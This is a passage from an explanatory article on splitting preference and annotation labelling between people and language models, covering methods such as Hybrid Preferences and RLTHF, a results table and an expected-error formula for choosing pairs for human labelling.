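The human time is small because the collections are small. A corpus a thousand times larger would contain roughly a thousand times as many uncertain phrases, so 15 minutes would become 250 hours. At that size, using the workflow on a sample and training a student model would make more sense. Honnibal points out that most commercial providers forbid customers to train such a student on their models' output, which is another reason to use open models.

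### Dividing preference pairs between people and models

Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is harder to divide between people and models, because people often disagree. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) sends selected pairs to people and lets a language model label the rest. It selects the pairs by predicting how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mix of human and machine labels, so it targets downstream performance more directly than a confidence score would.

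*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find GPT-4o's labeling mistakes. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and the reward model trains on those labels. If the reward model's scores strongly contradict a label, the software reverses it. If the scores are nearly equal or contradict the label only mildly, people label the pair. The reward model then trains again on the corrected data, and the process repeats.

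People labelled 6% of the pairs from the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset and 7% of a set of Reddit summaries. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred answers from a model trained on each set of labels to answers from the starting model.

| Labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% or 7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% or 7% human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
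| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the pairs made a clear difference on dialogue. The lead over fully human labels is only about two points on each task and may be partly due to chance. Xu and colleagues attribute the lead to leaving noisy human labels out of the reward model's training.

A few human labels can have little effect on training when mixed with many machine labels. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated each human-labelled pair in the training data, usually four times, and left out many doubtful machine labels. On dialogue, the reward model's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. Without these two steps, it reached only 75.8% with the same number of human-labelled pairs.

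Spending human labels where they raise average accuracy most can neglect people whose preferences a model predicts badly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, address this for chatbots that adapt to different users. They first estimate how wrong a cheap model's label is likely to be by comparing it with the average prediction of three larger models:

expected error = q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

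Here p is the probability the cheap model gives to the first answer being preferred, and q is the average of the larger models' probabilities. If p is 0.9 and q is also 0.9, the expected error is 0.09. If q is 0.4 instead, the expected error is 0.49, and the pair moves up the list for human labelling. The cheap model's confidence is the same in both cases, so it could not have been used to tell them apart. The estimate still fails when the larger models make the same mistake as the cheap one.

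The method then gives extra weight to chosen groups and to users whose preferences the labels represent poorly. At the main setting, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for a user whose labels score 0.7 out of 1 as for one whose labels score 0.9. With human labels on 20% of the pairs, the trained model closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training only on machine labels and only on correct labels. The users were fictional characters with generated preferences, so the result may not carry over to real people, whose choices are less consistent.
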